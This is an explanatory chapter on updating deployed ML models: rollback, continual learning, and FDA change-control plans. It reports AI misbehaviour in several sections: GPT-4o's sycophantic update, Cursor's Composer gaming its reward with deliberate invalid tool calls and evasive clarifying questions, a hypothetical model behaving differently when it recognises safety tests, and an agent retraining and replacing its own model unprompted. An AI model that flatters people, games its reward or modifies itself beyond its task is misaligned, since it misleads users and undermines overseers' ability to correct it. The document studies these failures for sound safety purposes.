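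These counts come from a single pipeline at a company with unusually good engineers and tools, and they cover only the failures that people noticed. A model can get worse without setting off a crash alarm. Underwood (2021) says in *ML Outage Fable* that many incidents are first detected in public because model quality is hard to monitor. Huyen expects the share of failures specific to machine learning to grow as companies get better at preventing the ordinary ones.

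O'Reilly's guide reports that many outages in large Google services came from releasing models of lower quality or in an incompatible format. After such incidents, teams developed and practised rollback procedures, and engineers could then deal with a bad model within an hour. In one global outage, new models relied on software features missing from the older production programs, and the same mismatch slowed the rollback. Google now encourages an automatic compatibility check before both deployment and rollback.

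Most of these faults show up without labels, so a canary can catch them quickly. Suppose one release in 200 would block every card payment for a day. Even if each wrongly blocked payment cost the bank only €1, the expected loss would be about €5,000 per release. A one-hour canary would catch this fault. It would also delay a good model, which would cost about €400 when the gift card gang is active. The bank should use a short canary to check that the candidate works, and rely mainly on offline tests and shadow running to judge whether it predicts better. Software can run the canary and reverse the release automatically, but the operator still has to test that software because canaries can fail. A commentary from the IEEE Computer Society lists misconfigured canary releases and incorrect routing between model versions among recurring causes of AI incidents.

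### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

A working model can also pass through every stage and then turn out to behave badly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

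OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

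Before release, the candidate did well in offline tests of its abilities and behaviour. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' vague doubts against the good test results and released the update.

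The A/B test relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of this was the kind of evidence that had helped to cause the problem, since people may rate flattering answers highly. A larger canary with the same measurements might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. Harm from repeated agreement can also appear only after a short test has ended. Willison (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

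Murphy and Underwood report that Microsoft used similar evidence to check new models in the interface of Azure, its cloud service. It had other language models judge the output and counted how many employees pressed the equivalent of a thumbs-up button. Murphy and Underwood think these checks can catch outrageous answers but don't give a clear measure of quality.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It monitored the model over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what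 went wrong* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on April 29 that the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users would follow.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release, and announce even small updates. We can't tell from one episode how often testers' doubts are justified, so the new rule may delay some good updates. But OpenAI could have spent a few more days investigating the doubts with little harm, since the previous version was working.

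### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes only a model's future outputs. OpenAI couldn't take back the advice people had received from the sycophantic model. If the bank released its weaker fraud model to everybody and replaced it after four days, the thieves would keep the extra €80,000. The bank could contact customers whose payments the model had wrongly blocked, but only if the bank had recorded which model made each decision.

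The bad model also affects later training data. If it was in service from day 200 to day 203, payments from those four days start to enter the 90-day training window on day 230, and the last of them stay until day 322. The pipeline should mark all records from those days so that the team can exclude or correct them before the next retraining.

Restoring the weights alone may make matters worse. Suppose the bank released a candidate together with new code that supplies payment amounts in cents. If the team restored the old model but kept the new code, every amount the model received would be 100 times too large. Likewise, a search service that goes back to an old model also needs that model's embeddings. *A common mistake when using embeddings in ML applications* warns against mixing embeddings from different model versions.

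Going back to the incumbent is also an update. Customers and staff may have adjusted to the candidate, and the incumbent will again get wrong every case that only the candidate got right.

The incumbent may also be out of date. In RAR, a candidate exists only because the incumbent's accuracy has fallen, so every rollback returns to a model with a known problem. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that in credit, healthcare and fraud detection an automatic rollback can silently restore such a model, and they recommend keeping a person involved. Software can safely reverse a release that crashes or blocks everybody. When the candidate works but predicts slightly worse in some respects, a person should compare its faults with the incumbent's. For example, if the gift card gang is active, a candidate that catches its frauds may be better than the incumbent despite blocking slightly too many other customers.

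### What an exact restoration requires

Teams that build ordinary software can often fix a bad release by correcting the code and building a new version. Murphy and Underwood point out that building a new large model can take months and cost millions of dollars, and even changing its prompt or fine-tuning can take days or weeks if the team tests the result properly. Restoring a stored earlier version may therefore be the only quick fix. They argue that a model's version should identify its training data, any later training, the model itself and the rules around it, such as filters and the system prompt. A full backup of a self-updating pipeline must include somewhat more than these.

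| What to store | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | To run the same model |
| Code that prepares the inputs, with the expected columns and units | To give the model the inputs it learned to use |
| Versions of the serving software and its libraries | To avoid a mismatch like the one in Google's outage |
| Decision thresholds and any adjustment of the scores | To turn the same score into the same decision |
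| Embeddings and other stored model outputs | To keep them compatible with the restored model |
| System prompt, filters and other rules, for a language model | To restore the behaviour users saw |
| Training data version and a record of each training step | To retrain without suspect data |
| Training state and position in the data stream | To continue training without skipping or repeating examples |
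| Baselines used by the monitoring system | To compare new data with the right reference |
| A log of the model version behind each answer | To find the people and records affected |

Deletion rules may prevent the operator from keeping some of the training data. The operator can still restore the old model, but may be unable to retrain it with a suspect data source excluded.

The operator also has to practise restoring these backups. O'Reilly's guide recommends regular rollback tests for the model and its serving software, because an untested procedure probably doesn't work. A useful drill is to restore last month's fraud model in the current production environment, run it on a fixed set of payments, and compare the results with its original scores. Any unexplained difference means the backup is incomplete or something around the model has changed.

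Companies that use another firm's model through an online service usually can't run this drill. Murphy and Underwood note that two requests to "GPT-4o" a couple of hours apart may reach different systems, because the provider can change the model, its prompt or its safety filters without changing the name. The customer can detect some changes by repeating a fixed set of requests, but only the provider can restore the earlier version.

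## Language models trained on live use

The fraud model outputs one number, and a month later the bank usually learns whether the payment was fraudulent. When a language model drafts an email or repairs a program, many different answers can be good, and nobody labels the one it gave. According to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), real interactions rarely produce a numerical reward. The system usually receives text, such as an error message or the user's next request, and has to infer from it whether the answer was good.

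User feedback often leaves the right update uncertain. Suppose a user asks for an email to a client and replies "too long" to the draft. The user might want all emails to be shorter, or only those to this client, or only this one. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single message can imply several changes that apply in different circumstances, or provide no reliable basis for a lasting change.

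It is also hard to summarise a language model's behaviour in one score. A coding assistant could pass more tests while becoming long-winded or rewriting files it was not asked to touch. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that communication style and how much effort a model puts into a task matter to users, but that existing benchmarks do not capture them well. An update gate for a language model therefore needs many separate tests, and it can still miss a problem that none of them covers, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering users.

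### Updating notes or updating weights

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in such agents as updating the stored information around the model, the model's weights, or both. The stored information can include notes about a user, instructions and examples of earlier work, which software adds to the model's input when they are relevant. For example, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Claude appears to remember its users because software looks up facts from past chats in a separate database, without changing the model's weights.

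Notes are easier to inspect and reverse than changes to a model's weights. If a coding assistant has stored the instruction "this team never writes tests", an engineer can read it, see when it was added and delete it. Engineers have no reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out. The operator can restore an earlier checkpoint, but that also removes everything useful the model has learned since.

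Updating the weights can work better, though. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested a defending language model with 8 billion parameters, which had to obey complicated rules while an attacking model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. The defender went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and a program checked whether it had obeyed the rules. One version of the defender kept examples from earlier scenarios in its input. Others used the same kind of experience to train an adapter. The table shows how often each version obeyed the rules across all five groups at the end, and how far its score on earlier groups had fallen from its best.

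| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | Not applicable |
| Examples in the input | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| Weight updates, REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| Weight updates, PPO | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| Weight updates, self-distillation | 75.2% | 4.2 |

REINFORCE++ and PPO are reinforcement learning methods that use numerical rewards, while self-distillation can also use feedback in words. Reusing each example in several updates helped up to a point. With REINFORCE++, performance improved when examples stayed in use for up to 25 updates but became unstable at 50.

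The result shows that changing the weights does not always cause more forgetting than adding to the input. But Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same kind, so a model that had forgotten how to write code would have scored as well. They also had a program that could grade every answer, which most live products lack. Adding examples to the input is a weak form of note-taking, and a short written rule, such as "ignore claims that the instructions have changed", might have worked better.

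### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor trains its Composer coding model on the reactions of people using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the process in a post that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Each cycle works as follows:

1. Cursor puts a checkpoint into service, and its software records how users respond to the model's work.
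2. The system collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

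The process takes about five hours. Cursor wants it to be fast so that the model being trained is the same, or almost the same, as the one that produced the data. Training on an older model's behaviour is harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but simulated users are much less realistic than simulated computers, and training on real use removes the errors they introduce.

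Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5 in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3%. The results are encouraging, but the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

The improvements are also too small to measure easily within one cycle. Suppose 10% of messages expressed dissatisfaction before the update. A relative fall of 3.13% would reduce this to about 9.7%, and a test would need roughly 140,000 messages for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one five-hour update achieved a tenth of that improvement, the test would need 100 times as many messages, or 14 million for each version.

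At full speed, the loop could produce about 1,750 checkpoints a year. A loss of 0.01 percentage points on some ability would be too small to detect in any one comparison, but repeated at every checkpoint it would add up to more than 17 points in a year. Jackson and colleagues do not say which earlier version they compare each checkpoint with, or how large a regression has to be to block a release. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version as well as with its predecessor would catch this gradual decline.

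Cursor has a large advantage over the fraud team because its users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit. The company expects this to change as agents take on longer tasks in the background. Feedback would then arrive less often, but each piece would be more informative because the user would be judging a finished job. If a job took a day, the model that started it could be four or five checkpoints out of date by the time any feedback arrived. Cursor would then have to update its model less often or train on the behaviour of older models.

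### How Composer gamed its reward

Cursor found two cases in which Composer learned to protect its reward without doing better work.

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. Suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and the model succeeds with probability $p$. A valid attempt scores $2p - 1$ on average, while a discarded example in effect scores 0, so an invalid call is the better choice whenever $p$ is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the example, an invalid call then scores −1, so a valid attempt is better whenever $p$ is above zero.

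The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user a clarifying question, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Some clarifying questions are useful, so Cursor could not simply penalize all of them. But the reward never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share.

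Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of cheating more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will complain. Each attempt to game the reward therefore helps developers find a flaw to fix.

This is plausible for failures that users notice, such as getting questions instead of code, but less convincing for failures they like or can't see. Users will soon remove an edit with an obvious bug, but one with a subtle security hole may stay in their code for years, and a reward for lasting edits would count it as a success. Both of Cursor's cases also changed something easy to count, which software can monitor automatically, but Cursor's engineers still had to recognise what the model was doing and redesign the reward.

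### What happens after many updates

Most research on learning from users covers only a few rounds of training. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small language models through up to a year of simulated daily updates, in 127 runs. In most of them, a model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped for products in a simulated online store. It attempted 30 tasks a day, and each night it trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes, along with some from recent days. Its score on a separate set of shopping tasks started at about 13 out of 100.

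When the judge used the true outcome, the score rose to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. In a year-long test, models that judged themselves after receiving the user's reaction peaked at 52 around day 6, had returned to their starting score by day 14, and ended the year at 5. This method would have looked successful in a one-week trial, but two weeks would have been long enough to show the decline.

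Kongsilp then used a separate model to judge the users' reactions. The shopping model couldn't alter this judge, but the judge could still mistake politeness for approval. In one case, the shopping model bought nothing, and the simulated user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave this the top score. In three of five runs, the shopping model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

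Such a small mistake could do so much damage because the model was learning whether to finish a purchase. Before training, it usually browsed the store until it ran out of steps, and it bought something in only 19% of tests. Successful examples taught it to complete the purchase, but failed ones taught it not to, which led to more failures, more polite thanks and more bad examples.

An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. With this judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although almost all the examples they learned from were sound. Kongsilp attributes the fall to having too few examples. A strict judge rejects many good examples along with the bad ones.

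A judge that relies on users' reactions can't detect failures the users don't know about, even if it interprets every reaction correctly. In a simulated customer-service test, customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking or order. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

These models are tiny, and Kongsilp designed the simulated shoppers, so the speed of the collapse may not carry over to a product like Composer. Larger models may also be better judges of their own work. The customer-service result applies more widely because it depends on what the user can see. A company should check a random sample of apparent successes against the facts, for example by looking up whether the booking changed, before it trains on the rest.

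### Repairing failures with Pioneer Agent

Cursor's loop learns from everything users do. *Pioneer Agent* describes a more selective system, built by Fastino Labs, which starts from a deployed model's failures. A person or another language model has already marked each answer as a pass or a fail and supplied corrections. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then does the work an engineer would otherwise do:

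1. It groups the failures by type and decides which ones training could fix. A badly written prompt, for example, needs a different remedy.
2. It tests the deployed model on new inputs of each type, to check that the weakness is real.
3. It builds a small training set. About half consists of corrected examples, and the rest combines similar-looking cases that need a different answer with a sample of the previous training data.
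4. It trains a new model and tests it on the failures and on cases that the old model got right.
5. It accepts the new model if it scores at least 96% on the failures, a target the agent can lower, and gets no more than two of the old successes wrong. Otherwise it tries again or goes back to the best earlier version.

A model that reaches the target must also pass the tests used for the previous version, which makes it harder for an update to undo an earlier repair. Each training run starts from the original base model, so the latest data set fully determines what training has added. To undo an update, the agent can go back to the previous data set without reversing a series of weight changes.

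The limit of two regressions is loose for a small test and strict for a large one. If the agent tests 100 old successes and finds two regressions, the true regression rate could easily be as high as 6%. With 10,000 old successes, the same limit would reject almost any retrained model, since even harmless retraining changes some answers.

The researchers tested the system on seven tasks with artificial logs. The logs arrived in three batches, in which 15%, 25% and then 40% of the examples were harmful to learn from, such as questions with false premises. They compared the system with naive retraining, which used every example, including many whose corrections were wrong or missing. The table shows scores before the first batch and after the last. The summarisation scores measure overlap with a reference summary.

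| Task and model | Pioneer Agent | Naive retraining | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.9 → 81.2 | 71.6 → 64.7 | 4.3 | 16.5 |
| School mathematics, Llama 3.2-3B | 27.8 → 34.8 | 19.8 → 14.5 | 8.0 | 20.3 |
| Science questions, Llama 3.2-3B | 74.2 → 78.4 | 52.9 → 55.8 | 21.3 | 22.6 |
| Trivia, Llama 3.2-3B | 73.5 → 76.1 | 34.0 → 33.1 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | 89.0 → 90.3 | 74.4 → 72.5 | 14.6 | 17.8 |
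| News summaries, Qwen3-8B | 38.9 → 43.1 | 10.9 → 6.5 | 28.0 | 36.6 |
| Dialogue summaries, Qwen3-8B | 35.6 → 41.4 | 21.7 → 16.8 | 13.9 | 24.6 |

Naive retraining lost only 0.9 points on the trivia task and improved on science questions. The paper's abstract says it "degrades by up to 43 points", but that figure is the final gap between the two systems on the trivia task. On both tasks, most of the gap existed before either system received any bad data. The mathematics results are better evidence that filtering helps, because most of the gap there appeared after the bad data was introduced.

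Pioneer Agent's scores also could not fall, because the system kept the old model whenever a new one did worse, while the naive version had to deploy every model it trained. A fairer comparison would have let the naive version revert to its old model too.

Another test used 572 mathematics questions, and every training example included a correct answer. Pioneer Agent scored 72.2%, while a model trained only on clean data scored 71.2%, a difference of about six questions. Naive retraining scored about 64%. This suggests that leaving out bad examples provides most of the benefit, and that the agent's more elaborate choices add little on this task.

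The researchers also tried two tasks closer to real deployment, using logs from models that had processed public benchmark data on Fastino's platform. Accuracy at sorting requests by purpose rose from 84.9% to 99.3%. The agent's next attempt scored 98.5%, so the agent restored the version that scored 99.3%. The score for finding names in text rose from 0.345 to 0.810 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both tasks have definite right answers. For open-ended work such as advice, the agent would rely on another language model to judge what counts as a failure, and its tests would miss the failures that model misses.

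### How fine-tuning weakens safety training

A language model's refusals of dangerous requests depend on the same weights as its other abilities, so an update can accidentally damage those refusals. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that this can happen even when the training data are harmless, and that most continual-learning methods protect task skills rather than safety behaviour.

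In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each on three harmless tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They tried all six orders and tested the models on 240 harmful requests. Every order left both models more likely to comply. On average, compliance rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

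The order of the tasks made a large difference. Training on science questions first raised Llama's compliance to only 10.4%, but compliance averaged 47.7% when science questions came last. Testing each data set separately would therefore not have shown how much damage the whole series would do. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that repeated training on new subjects compounds the loss of safety behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results broadly support this, though the damage did not grow at every step. In one order, Mistral's compliance fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the last task but remained above its starting level.

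The researchers then added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. Some were harmful requests with refusals, and the others were harmless requests with helpful answers. The researchers used the safety examples to train the model on the supplied answers (replay), to keep its outputs close to the original model's (distillation), or both. The table gives averages over three task orders. The harmless requests in the test were chosen to look like harmful ones.

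| Training | Mistral: complied with harmful requests | Mistral: refused harmless requests | Llama: complied with harmful requests | Llama: refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

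Replay almost eliminated harmful compliance, but it made Mistral refuse two-thirds of these harmless requests. Distillation kept the models close to their original behaviour, which is useful for Llama but preserves Mistral's high rate of harmful compliance. Before choosing a method, an operator has to decide which of a model's original behaviours are worth keeping.

A gate that measured only task performance would not have detected any of this, because Mistral's final score for completing code was between 53.2 and 54.1 whichever method the researchers used. A loop that rewarded high user ratings might even favour the less safe model, because Llama refused far fewer harmless requests after training on the tasks alone, and most users would probably welcome that.

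These are small, older models, and the researchers used supervised training on fixed data. Reinforcement learning on live use might do less damage, since it often causes less forgetting. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from applying self-distillation to recorded conversations, where the teacher is given the user's next message instead of an example answer. This improved scores on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without harming other abilities. But the recorded users weren't responding to the updated model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the model kept learning from people's reactions to its latest version.

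### Whether safety evaluations expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that continual learning undermines the usual way of testing AI systems. A developer normally trains a model, freezes its weights, has it evaluated and releases it. The evaluation stays relevant because users get the same model that the evaluators tested. If the weights change during use, the evaluation gradually becomes out of date. Computer scientist Yejin Choi made a similar point at Davos, saying that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore", according to the publication Transformer.

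The Oxford article illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Conversations with security researchers teach it more about attacking software, so the original test of its dangerous abilities is out of date. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so training it to satisfy them makes it refuse less often. It might also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than in ordinary use. All three changes could happen without an attacker. The loss of refusals is the best supported, because of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results, although their models were not learning from users.

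A company may still be able to freeze and test each version of a model that learns from live use. The Oxford article accepts this for occasional updates. Cursor updates its model much more often, but it also produces separate checkpoints and tests each one before release. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends managing continual learning this way, with numbered versions, a check for regressions before each release, a rollback plan, and a record of what changed and who approved it.

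A model that learns from live use can still be evaluated, as the reply says, because a checkpoint that nobody alters is as testable as any other model. But a thorough evaluation can take much longer than the five hours Cursor's loop needs to produce a new checkpoint. If outside experts needed two weeks to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the loop could have produced 67 newer checkpoints by the time they finished. Only automated tests can keep up, and they cover only the problems somebody thought to include. Reusing the same tests to choose among hundreds of checkpoints also makes the results less trustworthy, as with any reused holdout.

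Freezing the weights doesn't fully solve the problem either. An agent that stores new instructions for itself can behave differently from the one that evaluators tested, even though its weights are identical. The operator would have to save a copy of those instructions with each version of the model and test the two together.

The reply also assumes that the operator decides when the weights change. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being told to.

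The Oxford article suggests limiting how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again when it reaches that limit. Choosing what to measure is difficult. The article expresses the hope that researchers will eventually be able to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a simple version of this idea by tracking a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing. In Mistral, a limit based on this measure would have favoured the less safe model. Distillation kept the direction almost unchanged (0.976 similarity to the original), but the model still complied with 46.7% of harmful requests. Replay moved the direction much further (0.718 similarity), and compliance fell to 1.0%.

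Measuring the behaviour itself is more reliable for now, provided that each checkpoint is compared with the last fully evaluated version. Suppose Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.1 percentage points at each five-hour checkpoint. On a test of 240 requests, that adds about one harmful answer every four checkpoints, far too little to show that any checkpoint is worse than the one before. After 50 checkpoints, a little over ten days, compliance would have risen by five points. The model would then give 12 more harmful answers than the evaluated version, which is just enough to be statistically significant. A larger test would detect the increase sooner, and software could then stop further releases until people had evaluated the model again.

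## Approving future changes in advance

A regulator normally approves one tested version of a product, but a self-updating pipeline keeps replacing that version. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a significant change, which is impractical for a model that retrains every week.

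A regulator can approve a model's update procedure together with the model. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass, and the regulator reviews this predetermined change control plan before the medical device goes on sale. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. A manufacturer no longer has to submit a new application for a change that follows an authorised plan.

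### The three parts of an FDA plan

The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition, from August 2025, recommends the same three parts.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from more types of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients for whom there was too little data before. The description also states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A plan can allow a different model at each hospital, but the manufacturer must explain which local conditions justify the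 difference.

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change, including data, retraining, performance tests and release. The developers must not have access to the test data, and if they plan to use the same test data repeatedly, the FDA asks how they will avoid fitting the model to it. The protocol sets the pass mark in advance and requires each new version to be compared with both the original device and the latest one. The FDA's suggested questions also include whether the manufacturer has criteria for a rollback.

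If a candidate fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the change out of service. The manufacturer may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable if a server crashed during the test. But a manufacturer that looks for such problems only after failures will give bad candidates extra chances to pass.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both separately and in combination, because two changes that are harmless alone can cause problems together. For example, a plan might allow a model to accept a new scanner and also to retrain on recent images. If most of the recent images came from the new scanner, retraining could make the model worse at reading images from the old one.

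### A sample plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices monitors patients in intensive care. It reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the ones below are invented.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer commits to |
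|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the same network on the same signals, at most once a year, with one version for all hospitals |
| Data | Use complete recordings, including periods with no alarm; keep the test hospitals out of training |
| Correct answers | Three doctors judge each episode without seeing which model raised an alarm |
| Trigger | Retrain after 5,000 new labelled episodes, or if false alarms rise by 20% |
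| Pass mark | Significantly fewer false alarms than the version in service, and sensitivity no more than three percentage points below either that version or the original |
| Release | An engineer approves the result; ten hospitals receive the update a month before the others |
| Rollback | Restore the previous version if alarms fail to sound or if reviewers confirm an unexpected rise in missed emergencies |
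| Main risk | More missed emergencies in a small group, such as patients with pacemakers, which the team tests separately |

The sensitivity test uses $n = 600$ emergencies. Let $n_+$ be the number that only the candidate detects and $n_-$ the number that only the older version detects. At the 5% level, the candidate passes if

$$\frac{n_+ - n_-}{n} - 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{n_+ + n_-}}{n} > -0.03$$

Suppose the original detects 540 emergencies and the candidate detects 536. Of these, 20 are detected only by the original and 16 only by the candidate. The candidate's sensitivity is 0.7 points lower, and the lower bound on the difference is −2.3 points, so it passes the sensitivity requirement. If it also cuts false alarms from 2,000 to 1,500 over the same 1,000 patient-days, the manufacturer can release it.

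Next year's candidate goes through the same test on 600 new emergencies. When it disagrees with the version in service, it is right 15 times and wrong 21 times. The lower bound is −2.6 points, so it passes this comparison too. When it disagrees with the original, it is right 12 times and wrong 24 times. The lower bound is now −3.6 points, so the update fails. Without the second comparison, the device could have lost a little sensitivity every year. Feng and colleagues designed their approval policies to prevent this kind of gradual decline.

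The test also limits how often the manufacturer can update. If the two versions disagree on 6% of emergencies, a test with 600 emergencies gives an equally sensitive candidate about a 91% chance of passing this part. But if the test hospitals record two emergencies a day, collecting 600 takes ten months, so automating the engineer's final decision would save very little time.

### Automatic updates and changes outside the plan

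The law allows automatic updates, and the FDA says it will consider plans that include them. It regards automatic updates as more complex than those that involve a person, and suggests that manufacturers set limits on what the software may change and discuss the plan with the agency early. In November 2024, an FDA official said that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive.

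Some limits make an automatic change easy to test in advance. Suppose the alarm sounds when the model's risk score exceeds 0.7, and the plan lets software adjust this threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 at each hospital. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of alarms, both true and false, so the manufacturer can test the two ends of the range and know that every setting in between will give intermediate results on the same patients. Retraining has no such simple range, because even a small change to the weights can cause negative flips. A plan for automatic retraining has to rely on the test that follows each retraining.

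A manufacturer can't use a plan to change what a device is for. In one of the FDA's examples, the patient monitor's manufacturer finds that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another, software that helps doctors assess skin lesions would need a new application before patients could use it themselves.

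Even a change listed in the plan falls outside it if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different method to establish the correct answers. The company probably needs to submit a new application. Ignoring the plan would generally make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA could seek to have it seized. The manufacturer also has to apply again to change the plan itself.

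A related safeguard applies to new devices, many of which reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the new device must be compared with the version the FDA reviewed, not one its manufacturer has since updated under the plan.

### How manufacturers have used these plans

Few AI-enabled medical devices have a predetermined change control plan, though estimates of the share differ. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) reports that 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans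 among 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%.

A third study makes the counts harder to reconcile. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which used data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Adding those 22 to the 28 from 2024 already gives 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. The FDA's records may explain part of the discrepancy, since its database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for nine of the 34. The study also reports 170 devices with plans across all medical fields, but that total probably includes devices without AI, which can have plans too.

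The radiology plans mostly cover retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, and improvements to the algorithm. None of the public summaries describe continuous monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may include both, because manufacturers can keep trade secrets out of the summaries. But a hospital that relies on the summary can't tell when its device will change.

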